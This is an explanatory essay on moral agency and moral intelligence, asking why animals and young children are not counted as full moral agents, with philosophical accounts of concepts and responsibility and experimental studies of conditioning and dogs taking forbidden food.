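# Moral intelligence and full moral agency: why animals and young children are not counted as full moral agents

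## What are a moral agent, a moral patient and moral intelligence?

Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear moral responsibility for what one does. Philosophers take the typical human adult as the standard case, and most of them deny the capacity, wholly or in part, to animals and young children. Borchert and Dewey list the usual reasons for denying it to animals, which are that they lack rationality, self-consciousness, language, autonomy or moral concepts. The lack of moral concepts is the subject here. According to this argument, a being with no idea of theft or fairness cannot fairly be blamed for stealing or cheating. Moral intelligence is the ability to use moral concepts in new situations. Whether full moral agency depends on this ability is partly a philosophical question about what responsibility requires and partly a question about who has the ability,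 which psychologists study by experiment.

Suppose a lodger in a shared house leaves a sandwich on the kitchen table on four different days, and each time it disappears. On Monday the dog waits for the room to empty and eats it. On Tuesday the landlady's three-year-old takes it. On Wednesday another lodger, an adult who knows whose sandwich it is, eats it because he does not feel like going to the shop. On Thursday a household robot, told to bring its owner lunch, serves the sandwich. The lodger who left it goes hungry each time. Which of the four did wrong?

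Most people would name the adult and hesitate over the others. They might scold the dog, tell the child that the sandwich was not hers, and complain about the robot to the firm that made it, but resenting any of the three as they would resent the adult would seem out of place. A dog owner's account in Quartz's *Can there be a “very good dog?”* shows why people hesitate. Her dog Mu waited until she was gone, took some chocolate and afterwards looked sheepish. The owner felt sure that Mu knew the act was forbidden, and Mu's restraint in her presence suggested that the dog could have held back. But she adds that calling the act bad credits Mu with a morality that some philosophers would say dogs lack.

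### Agents and moral agents

An agent is a being that acts, rather than a thing that events merely happen to. Andrews (2013), in *Ape Autonomy?*, quotes a reference work according to which young children and animals may be agents "in the way that stones, plants and cars are not". The lower boundary is less clear. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that some philosophers require only goal-directed behaviour, and on their accounts bacteria and simple reinforcement-learning programs (programs that adjust their behaviour to a reward signal) are agents too. The agency that matters for morality is more demanding because it involves intentional action, which on the standard theory is an event with the right causal connection to beliefs, desires and intentions. The kitchen robot is an agent on the minimal accounts, but whether it is one on the demanding account depends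 on whether anything in it counts as a belief or an intention.

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for what it does. On the usual conception, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), other people can hold a moral agent responsible and, in the right circumstances, praise or blame it. Many agents are not moral agents. Semler's example is the toddler, who acts but, in her view, does not yet have moral concepts.

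A moral agent need not be morally good. The adult who ate the sandwich is as much a moral agent as the most scrupulous person in the house, and only a moral agent can behave immorally in the full sense. So whether dogs are moral agents is a different question from whether they are nice, and a story about a loyal dog is little help in answering it.

### Causing a loss and answering for it

All four takers were causally responsible for the loss of the sandwich, as a gust of wind could be. Moral responsibility is the relation to an act that makes it proper for others to hold the doer to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a young child, who can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has also caused an outcome,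 but may deserve no blame for it.

Suppose the adult lodger had made an identical sandwich that morning and took the other one by mistake. He has an excuse, but he is still a moral agent and would need another excuse if he took someone's sandwich tomorrow. On the traditional view, the dog needs no excuse, because the demand to respect other people's property never applied to it. When philosophers say that animals and very young children are not moral agents, they mean that these beings are exempt from blame altogether, rather than excused for a particular act.

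Medieval European courts tried and publicly punished farm animals, dogs, rodents and even insects, so they seem to have ignored the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars think the courts were addressing the human onlookers and did not sincerely believe the animals were guilty. If so, the judges understood the distinction.

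In ordinary speech, "responsibility" has several meanings. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, observes that people can be responsible, become responsible, have responsibilities, claim responsibility and take it. A "moral responsibility" can also simply be a duty, as in the claim that a rich country has a moral responsibility to help a poor one. In the debate about moral agents, "moral responsibility" means accountability for one's acts.

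### Three things in one phrase

Even once responsibility is defined, "moral agent" covers several ideas. In *Moral agents*, Haksar (1998) counts as a moral agent anyone who is morally accountable for some of their conduct. Such a being has duties and obligations, and he adds that others can therefore praise or blame it. Semler cites this alongside Gary Watson's 2013 definition, which says that moral agents are those who "can, to a significant extent, act effectively and competently in moral matters". Watson also mentions autonomy, in the sense of self-government, and answerability to others, but Semler notes that he does not specify whether these are aids to competence or part of moral agency itself. She similarly objects that Haksar does not make clear whether a moral agent needs all the features on his list or only some.

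Together, the definitions include at least three properties: being under moral obligations, being accountable, and acting competently in moral matters. A typical adult has all three, so the phrase "moral agent" rarely causes trouble in daily life, but other beings can have some of these properties without the others.

Haksar gives a case in which someone seems to have an obligation without being accountable for it. We tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and we may punish the child if punishment does some good, but we do not think the child deserves to suffer for its wrongs, as Stalin might. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* holds that obligation and accountability cannot be separated, because anything subject to moral standards is thereby accountable under them. A defender of this view could reply that the "ought" addressed to a two-year-old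 is a teaching device and does not yet state an obligation. On either reading, saying "you ought not to" to a child, or "bad dog" to a dog, does not establish that the listener is a moral agent.

Competence can also exist without accountability. A better robot might work out whose food is whose and leave other people's alone for years. If it took someone else's food one day, the household would call for a repair, and it would be odd to feel betrayed. The opposite combination, accountability without competence, is the contested one. An adult who never bothers to notice what he owes others gets more blame for it, but he could notice if he tried. Whether it would still be fair to blame him if he couldn't is a central question in the dispute.

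Another difficulty, according to Andrews, is that if a moral agent must be able to meet the demands of morality, we have to know what those demands are, and moral theories disagree about them. A Kantian may require the ability to test one's principles by the Categorical Imperative, which roughly means asking whether one could will that everybody act on them. A utilitarian may require the ability to compare outcomes, and other theorists may require emotional connection with others or the virtues. Which beings count as moral agents therefore varies somewhat from theory to theory. Andrews notes that this is a problem for anyone who argues that apes are moral agents, because whatever capacity a researcher finds in apes, a critic can reply that moral agency requires a different one.

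### Full and partial agency

A full moral agent is a moral agent to whom the whole range of moral demands, praise and blame applies, as it does to a typical adult. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* uses the similar term "full ethical agents" and gives normal adult humans as the prime example. The word "full" allows for partial moral agency. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, places moral agency on a continuum from the amoral to the fully autonomous, with children somewhere in between, since they cannot sign contracts or buy tobacco and alcohol, and society does not hold them fully responsible for what they do. Only the last of these limits bears directly on moral agency. A sixteen-year-old who may not buy beer can still be fully to blame for stealing it, and is often above the age of criminal responsibility, which the law sets separately.

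Andrews regards children as limited moral agents because "ought" implies "can": nobody has a duty to do what is beyond them, and children are still developing their thinking and impulse control. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) also argues against a single threshold. Mark Rowlands has proposed a separate category, the moral subject, for a being that sometimes acts for moral reasons without being responsible for its acts. Semler leaves toddlers outside moral agency altogether. Some of this disagreement is about words. Under all of these views, the three-year-old in the kitchen may be told that the sandwich was not hers, but she does not deserve what the adult deserves.

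### Moral patients

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it is a moral agent. Haksar uses the term "moral recipient" for those who are owed consideration for their own sakes. In this sense, most moral agents are also moral patients, including the adult lodger, who can both do wrong and be wronged.

If a dog is not a moral agent, it can't be blamed for what it does, but that doesn't make it acceptable to kick the dog. The same holds for three-year-olds and for adults with severe cognitive disabilities, whom philosophers have also traditionally not counted as moral agents. If anything, their exemption from blame strengthens the case for treating them gently, because blame is one of the usual justifications for harsh treatment.

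Some theories tie moral concern to agency, so deciding that a being is not an agent can also exclude it from moral concern. On the Kantian view, as Haksar describes it, persons are the only moral agents and also the only moral recipients. Cruelty to animals is wrong on that view because it may indirectly harm persons. *Animals and Rational Agency* examines whether any animal reasons well enough to have moral standing under contractualism, the family of theories that derives moral rules from what rational agents could agree to. Utilitarians reject the link between agency and moral concern and extend concern to every being that can feel. Those who keep the link need a further argument to include human babies, who reason no better than many animals but whom hardly anyone would exclude from moral concern.

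Haksar doubts that a being could be a moral agent but not a moral patient, except in a weak sense of "moral agent" that includes robots and corporations. Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, which makes the possibility more serious. If she is right, and if only beings with feelings are moral patients, a machine without feelings could owe people consideration that they would not owe it.

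### Moral intelligence

Moral intelligence is the ability to apply abstract moral concepts correctly to unfamiliar situations. The concepts are abstract because no particular object or appearance defines them. A person can steal a sandwich, a bicycle or a bank password, though these have little visible in common. A person can apply a concept correctly without a worked-out moral theory; Semler suggests that having a concept is, roughly, being able to use it appropriately and accurately. The situations must be unfamiliar because someone who has memorised a list of forbidden acts can judge the listed cases correctly without understanding what unites them. For example, a new lodger who has never shared a kitchen can work out that she shouldn't take the sandwich on the table. She can also work out that she may take it once its owner leaves a note inviting everyone to help themselves, although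 the sandwich and the table look the same.

Philosophers seldom use the phrase "moral intelligence". They usually speak of moral competence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations, or of normative competence. Some speak of moral understanding, a term best kept for the grasp of why an act is right or wrong. These terms overlap but are not exact synonyms. For example, a person who could identify every theft but did not care about theft would have moral intelligence but might lack moral competence, because competence includes responding. In popular psychology and management writing, "moral intelligence" often means a broader set of skills and commitments that help people behave well.

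Asaro calls a robot morally intelligent when people have built an ethical system into it, and says it has "dynamic moral intelligence" when it can also learn new ethical lessons. The first standard is lower than the definition above, since built-in principles might work only in the cases that the designers foresaw. He argues that even a robot that learns would not be a fully autonomous moral agent. To be one, it might also need consciousness, self-awareness, the ability to feel pain or the ability to evaluate its own ethical system.

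### The thesis

On the claim examined here, moral intelligence is necessary for full moral agency, so anything that cannot apply moral concepts to unfamiliar cases is not a full moral agent, however clever or kind it may be. The claim does not imply that moral intelligence is sufficient. Semler lists four requirements for moral agency: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Moral intelligence covers moral concepts and perhaps some of moral understanding.

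The thesis is about having an ability, which a person need not use every time. The adult who ate the sandwich without thinking about its owner still has that ability, because they could have thought about her.

How strong the thesis is depends on the definition of "moral agent". If moral agents are by definition those who act competently in moral matters, as Watson holds, the thesis is close to a truism. If they are those whom others can fairly hold accountable, it is a substantive claim about fairness that people can reasonably reject. Attributionists do reject it, because they hold that blame can be fitting even when the wrongdoer could not have recognised the wrong, provided that the act reflects his own judgements about what matters. One convincing case of this kind, in which a person without moral intelligence was still open to the full range of blame, would refute the thesis, but a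 robot that classified every theft correctly and was responsible for nothing would not.

The usual argument about animals and young children combines this thesis with the factual claim that they lack moral intelligence or have too little of it. We can conclude by reflecting on blame that it is unfair to blame those who cannot recognise a wrong, but we can only find out what a chimpanzee or a three-year-old is able to recognise by observing each species and age separately. If a dog could reliably tell theft from borrowing in cases unlike any it had met, that would refute the factual claim about dogs but not the thesis about responsibility.

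## What does it take to apply a moral concept to an unfamiliar case?

Telling theft from borrowing in a new case involves several steps, and a person can go wrong at any of them. Suppose Priya has just started work at a café. While looking for the rota on the office computer, she finds that the manager has recorded every seven-and-a-half-hour shift as seven hours. Nobody has taught her about timesheets, and the situation looks nothing like the thefts she heard about as a child, in which somebody took a toy or a purse.

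She first has to notice what matters, namely that half an hour is missing from each shift and that the waiters don't know. She then has to decide which concept fits these facts, such as theft, a typing error, or an unpaid break that everyone agreed to. If she decides that it is theft, she has to treat that as a reason to tell the waiters. She has to weigh this reason against others, such as the risk to her own job and the chance that a café close to bankruptcy will shut, and then reach a verdict.

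Semler separates noticing a morally relevant feature from treating it as a reason, because a person can do one without the other. Someone might know that causing pain counts against an act but read faces badly and so fail to notice that he is causing it. Someone else might see that taking a short cut would injure a bystander and not count this against taking it. Semler also requires that the agent would decide differently if the reasons were different. For example, a person dividing money between two others might change the shares after learning that one had stolen from the other. Priya meets this requirement if she would drop the matter after finding that the waiters had agreed in their contracts to an unpaid half-hour break.

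People seldom work through these steps one at a time. An experienced waiter might glance at the timesheet and see theft at once. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares this kind of sensitivity to knowing a language. Children hear a lot of speech and, with little instruction in grammar, learn to understand sentences they have never heard before. Railton suggests that they may learn to pick up the ethically relevant features of situations in much the same way. If so, the five steps list what a correct judgement depends on, and people need not think through them to reach one.

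Some moral concepts take more steps to apply than others. To apply "theft" correctly, Priya only needs to notice the relevant facts and classify them. She also has to weigh the reasons for and against the act to judge whether it was "wrong, all things considered", because a theft can be justified.

### What having a concept involves

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe three main views of what a concept is. The default view in cognitive science is that a concept is a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language that the mind uses to build thoughts. Some philosophers instead think concepts are abilities. On this view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Others think concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express.

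Whether concepts are representations or abilities matters when a being only seems to have a concept. In an example from Daniel Dennett that Margolis and Laurence discuss, it may make perfect sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should bring its queen out early, even though its programmers know that nothing in the program represents that thought. On the ability view, anything that reliably sorted thefts from other takings and drew the right inferences would have the concept of theft, whereas on the representational view we would still have to ask how it did the sorting.

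Many philosophers add a requirement that Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 and called the generality constraint. In the formulation quoted in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011), anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which they have a conception. They must also be able to think the same thing about a different subject, that *b* is *F*. So a child who can think "Tom stole my ball" and "Mum bought the bread" should be able to think "Mum stole the bread" and "I stole Tom's ball". If she says "steal" only when someone takes something from her, she may be using the word only to protest.

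Philosophers dispute how freely a thinker must be able to recombine concepts. It is not obvious that someone who has the concepts of theft and the number seven must be able to think that seven stole a bicycle. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for the strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one, which is enough for the example of the child and the ball. Moral intelligence requires more than even the strong version, which concerns only which thoughts a being can have. A person could be able to think both "the manager stole from the waiters" and "the manager borrowed from the waiters" and have no idea which was true.

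### Eight cases

The following cases show how much more. In each, somebody takes or keeps something, or appears to.

| Case | What an onlooker could see | Is it theft? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger cuts a lock and rides away on the bicycle | An object leaves its owner | Yes | The owner did not agree |
| A furniture maker photographs a rival's unreleased chair and sells copies | The rival still has the chair | Many people would say so; lawyers usually call it infringement | Whether a design can belong to someone |
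| A former guest goes on using his host's password for a film service | A man watches a film | Disputed | What the host and the film service allowed |
| A woman pulls her own umbrella out of a stranger's bag | A hand goes into a stranger's bag | No | The umbrella is hers |
| A father takes bread from a merchant's locked store in a famine | A man breaks a lock and leaves with food | Disputed | Whether extreme need changes what the merchant may keep |
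| A manager shortens the hours on a timesheet | Someone types | Yes | The waiters have earned the pay |
| A magician slips a watch off a volunteer's wrist and hands it back | A pickpocket's movements | No | The volunteer agreed to take part |
| A customer notices that the cashier has given him too much change and pockets it | A cashier hands over money | Yes, or close to it | He knows that she has made a mistake |

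The clear thefts have no visible feature in common. The bicycle moves from one person to another, but the manager takes nothing out of anyone's hands, and the cashier hands over the money herself. The umbrella and the magician's trick look like thefts but are not. Someone who had learned what stealing looks like from stolen bicycles and purses would therefore miss some thefts and mistake other acts for theft.

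The bread case is hard for another reason. Thomas Aquinas held that a person in extreme need who takes another's goods does not, properly speaking, commit theft, because need makes the goods common property. Many people today would say that the father did commit theft but was right to do so. On both views he acted rightly, but for Aquinas the famine affects whether the concept of theft applies, while on the more common view the concept applies and the famine is one of the reasons to weigh afterward. A test that asked only "Is this stealing?" could therefore mark a thoughtful person wrong whichever answer they gave.

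### Can a rule capture the concept?

The cases may fall under one definition even if they don't look alike. On the classical theory that Margolis and Laurence set out, a concept consists of simpler concepts that give necessary and sufficient conditions, as "bachelor" supposedly consists of "unmarried" and "man". For theft, we might try "knowingly taking or keeping what belongs to someone else without that person's consent". This works well for the bicycle, the umbrella, the watch, the timesheet and the change. But to know whether a design "belongs" to its designer, we have to know who has a right to what. The law doesn't always settle that. If a government passed a law giving a minority's houses to other people, most of us would say that it had stolen them.

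In *Virtue and Reason* (1979) and *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell argued that the things a moral concept applies to need not form a group that anyone could pick out in purely descriptive terms. Someone who did not understand the concern behind the concept could study many past examples and still be unable to tell which new cases it applied to. McDowell also doubted that a good person's outlook could be written down as a set of rules, because however carefully we framed them, applying them mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases.

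Jonathan Dancy went further and defended particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of moral principles, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). His main argument is that a feature can be a reason in one case and no reason at all in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy says I have no reason to return it to you, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs.

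Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can reply that Dancy has stated only part of the reason. The full reason to return a book, they can say, is that I borrowed it from someone entitled to lend it, and that may count in favour of returning it in every case. W. D. Ross had already shown in 1930 how principles could allow for exceptions. He held that a duty such as keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act, but that a weightier duty can override it. On this view, we can't reach verdicts by applying rules mechanically, but we still need rules to know what to weigh.

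Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied differently in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, and other people mostly understand us. They argued that this would be a mystery if the cases had nothing descriptive in common, since a learner would have no pattern to pick up. A follower of McDowell can answer that there is a pattern but that only someone with the relevant moral concern can see it. I may be able to group the timesheet with the bicycle because I care about people keeping what is theirs, rather than because I have noticed some further neutral property they share.

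The eight cases count against any short rule about appearances, but not against a principle that itself contains words like "right" and "consent". There could also still be a descriptive pattern too complicated for anyone to state. That possibility matters for machines. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, whom Semler discusses, argue that robots cannot replicate moral judgement because morality cannot be codified, and so nobody can program moral deliberation. Semler answers that an artificial agent need not follow a rulebook.

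### Prototypes instead of rules

Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind and neuroscience, thinks people don't follow a rulebook either. *Rules* begins with animals that have no language in which to state a rule. An adult chimpanzee will chide a juvenile for taking food from an infant, and will even return the food. Churchland then describes a relative, Aunt Betty, who had lost the ability to produce or understand language (global aphasia) after a stroke. She still shared out pastries fairly among the children and comforted them when they cried. He also recalls a congressman who went on television to defend the public display of the Ten Commandments but could name only three when the host asked him to list them.

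Churchland's other argument is that a person who had to search through moral rules before acting would be too slow, as a chess player would be who searched through every possible sequence of moves. A player has perhaps thirty legal moves at each turn, so looking two moves ahead for each side means considering 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences. Looking four moves ahead for each side means considering almost a trillion, which would take a computer about three hours at 100 million sequences a second. No cyclic process in the brain runs faster than about a hundred cycles a second, so a grandmaster cannot be playing this way.

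He proposes that moral skill depends on learned prototypes. The brain represents a situation as a pattern of activity across many neurons. As a person meets more examples, the connections between the neurons change until similar situations produce similar patterns. The patterns for a category such as theft come to cluster around a typical case, the prototype. The person recognises a new case as theft when its pattern falls near enough to that cluster, and needs no stated rule to learn the category or apply it.

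This would explain how an experienced waiter could see at once what the manager had done. But the network must have learned to represent ownership and consent as well as visible movements, because a magician's hand and a pickpocket's hand look almost identical, while a timesheet looks nothing like a bicycle. Networks can learn such features, so this does not refute the account, but saying that "she compares the case with a prototype" explains little until we know which features she compares. Until then, the account is also hard to distinguish from stimulus generalisation, in which a trained response spreads to situations that resemble the trained one.

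Churchland's argument is also weaker against rules in general than against consciously recited rules. He assumes that a rule needs a public language. Those who believe in an inner language of thought would deny this, and could say that Aunt Betty's rules survived in a form that the stroke did not damage. She could also have learned what was fair during the decades when she could speak. The congressman's poor memory for the list shows only that he was not consulting it.

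### Following and giving explanations

Recognising a theft is one thing and knowing what makes it wrong is another. Alison Hills has given the best-known account of that second ability, which she calls moral understanding. In Hills's *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), *p* stands for a moral claim and *q* for the reason why it is true. Let *p* be "it is wrong of the manager to shorten the recorded hours" and *q* be "this keeps from the waiters, without their agreement, pay that they have earned". To understand why *p*, Priya must have six abilities, at least to some extent:

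1. She can follow someone else's explanation of why *p*. A colleague says that the waiters worked those hours and so the money is theirs, and Priya sees why that makes the manager's act wrong.
2. She can explain why *p* in her own words. She tells a friend that the manager might as well have gone through the waiters' wallets.
3. She can conclude that *p*, or that probably *p*, from *q*. If she hears only that the manager is keeping back earned pay without the waiters' agreement, she can work out that this is wrong.
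4. She can draw a similar conclusion from similar information. When she learns that a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit to pay for damage that the tenant did not do, she can conclude that he has acted wrongly too.
5. Given *p*, she can supply *q*. If someone tells her only that the timesheet entries are wrong, she can find the reason in the unpaid work and not in, say, the untidiness of the spreadsheet.
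6. Given a similar moral claim, she can supply the matching reason. Told that the landlord acted wrongly, she can point out that the deposit was the tenant's money.

Of the abilities on Hills's list, drawing conclusions and finding reasons in similar cases come closest to moral intelligence, because they require Priya to go beyond the case she started with. The list also includes giving explanations, which a person could fail to do even if they classified every theft correctly.

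Hills distinguishes moral understanding from moral knowledge. In her example, a seriously ill friend asks you to help her die, and you ask a priest whom you rightly trust. If he tells you what is right but not the reasons, you may know what to do without understanding why it is right. Understanding can also occur without knowledge. Someone who reads in a generally unreliable textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths does not know that he was evil, but may understand perfectly well why he was. Hills thinks that acting on one's own grasp of the reasons is part of full virtue. She accepts that children have to take some moral claims on trust, because they need something to start from.

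Sliwa disagrees that understanding consists of these abilities. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that it is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. Someone who has had wages withheld, for example, may understand the wrong better than someone who can explain it fluently.

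Aunt Betty is a difficult case for Hills. She could no longer follow a spoken explanation or give one in her own words, so taken literally, the list implies she had lost much of her moral understanding, though she still treated the children fairly. Hills could allow explanations without words, or accept that Aunt Betty kept her moral skill but lost her understanding. Critics who think such accounts over-intellectualise morality would say the list requires too much.

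### Moral rules and conventional rules

A person might apply "not allowed" to many new cases and still have no specifically moral concept, because she might see every prohibition as just a rule that somebody made. Semler therefore suggests that having moral concepts plausibly involves, at the very least, being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones (the moral/conventional distinction). For example, hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher says, whereas wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only if the school forbids it.

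Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists turned the distinction between morality and convention into a set of questions. The researcher describes an act and asks whether it would be all right if the teacher, or whoever is in charge, allowed it. A person who still says no is treating the act's wrongness as independent of authority. The researcher then asks whether the act would be all right in another school or country, and how bad it is. In the standard pattern, people judge moral violations to be wrong even if an authority allows them, wrong in other places too, and more serious than breaches of convention.

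Theft fits this pattern less neatly than hitting does, because authorities help to decide who owns what. If a teacher says the crayons are for everyone, a child who takes one is not stealing. The teacher has changed whether taking a crayon counts as theft, without making theft acceptable. So a child who answers "yes, it would be fine if the teacher said so" may not understand that theft is a moral matter, or may understand property well. The researcher has to ask the child why she gave that answer to find out which is true.

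Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues raised a more general challenge in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). They pointed out that earlier studies had relied heavily on the sort of harm that children do in playgrounds, and they gave adults a wider range of cases in an online questionnaire. In one, a ship's officer whips a sailor who has been drunk on duty. Participants were much readier to accept the whipping if it took place three hundred years ago, when the practice was common, than if it took place today. In another, military instructors physically abuse trainees, and more participants accepted this when the instructors' superiors had approved it than when they had forbidden it. Because many people's judgements of these acts varied with time or authority, Kelly and colleagues concluded that the standard answers do not reliably go together, even for harmful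 acts.

Defenders of the distinction reply that changing the date or the orders may change the act itself. Participants may have thought that discipline at sea was once a matter of survival, or that soldiers who volunteer for brutal training have consented to it. Some may have meant that the officer was not to blame, rather than that the whipping was right. These replies are plausible for some participants. But if "it was all right then" can express a moral judgement about consent or necessity, a researcher cannot tell from that answer alone whether the person has a moral concept.

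## How does understanding theft differ from being trained not to steal?

An owner can train a dog to leave a sandwich on the table without teaching it anything about whose sandwich it is. The owner does this through conditioning, a form of learning in which behaviour changes because of the rewards, punishments or signals that have accompanied it. A well-trained dog and an honest lodger might behave alike in the same kitchen for years, so to find out whether the dog has learned anything about theft, we need to know how the training works and what the dog does in situations it wasn't trained for.

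### Training a dog to leave food alone

Suppose the landlady's dog eats the lodger's sandwich, and she starts training it. She puts a piece of sausage on a low table and says "leave it". If the dog takes the sausage, she scolds it. If it holds back, even for a second, she gives it a biscuit. The words and the sight of food on the table are the signal, holding back is the response, and the biscuit or the scolding is the consequence. She makes the dog wait a little longer each time, and eventually it holds back without being told.

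A common way to model this kind of learning is as a running estimate of what an action is worth. Let *V* be the dog's estimate of the value of taking food from the table, and let *r* be the value of what actually follows when it does. After each attempt the estimate moves part of the way towards the result:

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the dog learns. Suppose the sausage is worth 2 and the scolding −5, so *r* is −3, and suppose *V* starts at 2 and *α* is 0.5. After one scolding, *V* is 2 + 0.5 × (−3 − 2) = −0.5, and after another it is −1.75. Taking food from the table has become unattractive to the dog, but no term in the calculation represents an owner or a right.

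In training, the consequence has to come quickly. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reviewed experiments showing that the longer a punishment is delayed, the less it suppresses the act. Lord (2011) found that delay matters for rewards too. When dogs were given food for touching a wand with their noses, a delay of two seconds slowed their learning and sometimes prevented it. An adult, by contrast, can learn in March that something he did in January was theft.

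If the consequences stop, the response usually weakens, which psychologists call extinction. A dog that tries the sausage and gets away with it will probably try again. But a dog that never tries cannot discover that the scolding has ended, so it may keep holding back. Feuerbacher and Wynne's *A History of Dogs as Subjects in North American Experimental Psychological Research* describes a dog that the psychologist William T. James trained with electric shocks to lift its paw at a signal. After James switched off the shocks, the dog lifted its paw another 600 times and still showed no extinction. So a dog that still leaves food alone long after its last scolding has not necessarily come to believe in the rule.

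### Generalisation by resemblance

In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured stimulus generalisation, the spread of a trained response to similar situations. They rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a disc lit with a single colour, such as a yellowish green with a wavelength of 550 nanometres. They then stopped the food and showed the birds other colours. The pigeons pecked most at the colour from their training, and less and less as the wavelength moved away from it. Groups trained at 530, 580 or 600 nanometres also pecked most at their own training wavelength. The resulting curve is called a generalisation gradient. Honig and Urcuioli later reviewed 25 years of the research that followed from the experiment.

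The landlady's dog should show something similar. If it has learned to leave sausage on the low table, it will probably leave cheese there too. It may hesitate over a plate on a chair, and it may not hesitate at all over a sandwich in an open bag in the hall. That situation is least like its training, although taking the sandwich would be just as much a theft.

The gradient can peak away from the trained stimulus. Stevenson (1966), in *Stimulus generalization*, taught 24 pigeons to tell a rewarded colour at 550 nanometres from an unrewarded one at 574. When she later showed some of them a range of colours around the rewarded one, they pecked most at 538 and 544 nanometres. They had not seen these colours in training, and both were further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one was. A dog's confident response to a new case is therefore not enough to show that it has a concept.

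Learned restraint may also carry over to new situations less readily than appetite does. Solomon discusses experiments by Neal Miller's group in which rats learned to run down an alley for food, then stopped because of electric shocks. When placed in a similar alley, they started running again. Miller's group inferred that the tendency to approach generalises more readily than the tendency to avoid. Solomon thought the experiments were biased, because the rats had practised a whole sequence of movements towards the food but no equally definite way of escaping the shock. If Miller's group was right, a dog trained not to steal sausages in the kitchen will be more likely to steal them in the dining room.

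Even a large change in behaviour can be limited to the setting where it was trained. Feuerbacher and Wynne describe five pointers from a line bred for extreme nervousness, which froze or cowered near people. Two researchers trained them to hunt quail and bring the birds back to a person, and on film they looked like normal dogs. But they did no better than before on the standard tests of nervousness.

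Animals can, however, generalise along more complex dimensions than colour. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs with people in them, and the birds went on to sort photographs they had never seen. The explanation that an animal is "just generalising" fits every possible result if we can choose the relevant resemblance after seeing the results. To test it, a researcher has to say beforehand what the animal is responding to, such as food on a table in the landlady's presence, and then change that feature while leaving the ownership of the food the same.

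### Dogs and forbidden food

Solomon gives an example of how strong a trained prohibition can be. In preliminary observations, he and his colleagues hit puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. The puppies ate the pellets eagerly, but if horsemeat was the only food, they would starve to death rather than eat it. Solomon attributed this partly to the pellets, since punishment works much better when the animal has another way to get what it wants.

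Solomon, Turner and Lessac followed this up in an experiment published in 1968. They punished puppies for eating meat, either at once or after a delay of 5 or 15 seconds, and later left the hungry puppies alone with the meat. The puppies punished at once held out longest, and those punished after 15 seconds gave in soonest. Scientific American describes a study from the late 1960s, apparently this one, in which the dogs reprimanded late kept doing the forbidden thing while showing signs of fear and appeasement.

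Solomon's puppies had learned to avoid horsemeat, and the ones that held out kept avoiding it after any reason to do so had gone. Their restraint might look like honesty to someone who saw only those puppies, but the meat belonged to nobody, and eating it wronged nobody. Almost everyone thinks a starving man's hunger matters when he takes a merchant's bread, whereas these puppies behaved as if their own hunger were irrelevant.

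Most later experiments have tested whether dogs take forbidden food when nobody is watching. In *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) are sensitive to the attentional state of humans* (2003), Josep Call and colleagues had a person forbid a dog to take a piece of food. She then either watched the dog or didn't, for example by closing her eyes or turning her back. When she watched, the dogs took less food and approached it less directly. Schwab and Huber found the same pattern with an ordinary command in *Obey or Not Obey?* (2006). Sixteen owners told their dogs to lie down, and for the next minute each owner watched the dog, read a book, watched television, turned away or left the room. The dogs stayed down most often or for longest when their owners were watching them.

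These dogs may have known that an owner with a book could not see them, or may simply have learned to associate open eyes facing them with scolding. In 2013, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tried to find out which by changing the lighting. A person forbade a dog to take food while lamps lit the person, the food, both or neither. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dogs steal more in the dark, says new study*, only dogs that had passed a pre-test on the commands took part. There were 84 of them, and National Geographic (2013) reported that they were four times as likely to steal in the dark as in the light. Only the light on the food made a difference. The dogs had not simply learned to avoid lit food, because they approached it faster than unlit food when they were alone. The researchers concluded that dogs may take into account whether a human can see the food.

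Newer experiments have had mixed results. Szewczak (2023), in *Do dogs use self-experience in a perspective-taking task?*, let dogs discover that one of two coloured tunnels had a see-through screen and the other an opaque one. She then placed forbidden treats in front of both and hid behind a curtain at the far end, where she could see only the treat by the see-through tunnel. If the dogs had used their own experience of the tunnels to work out what she could see, they should have gone first to the treat by the opaque tunnel. The 60 dogs in her analysis showed no such preference overall. Terriers did prefer the opaque tunnel, but they preferred it even when she had left the room. But the dogs approached the food more slowly when she was behind the curtain than when she was gone, although they could not see her in either case.

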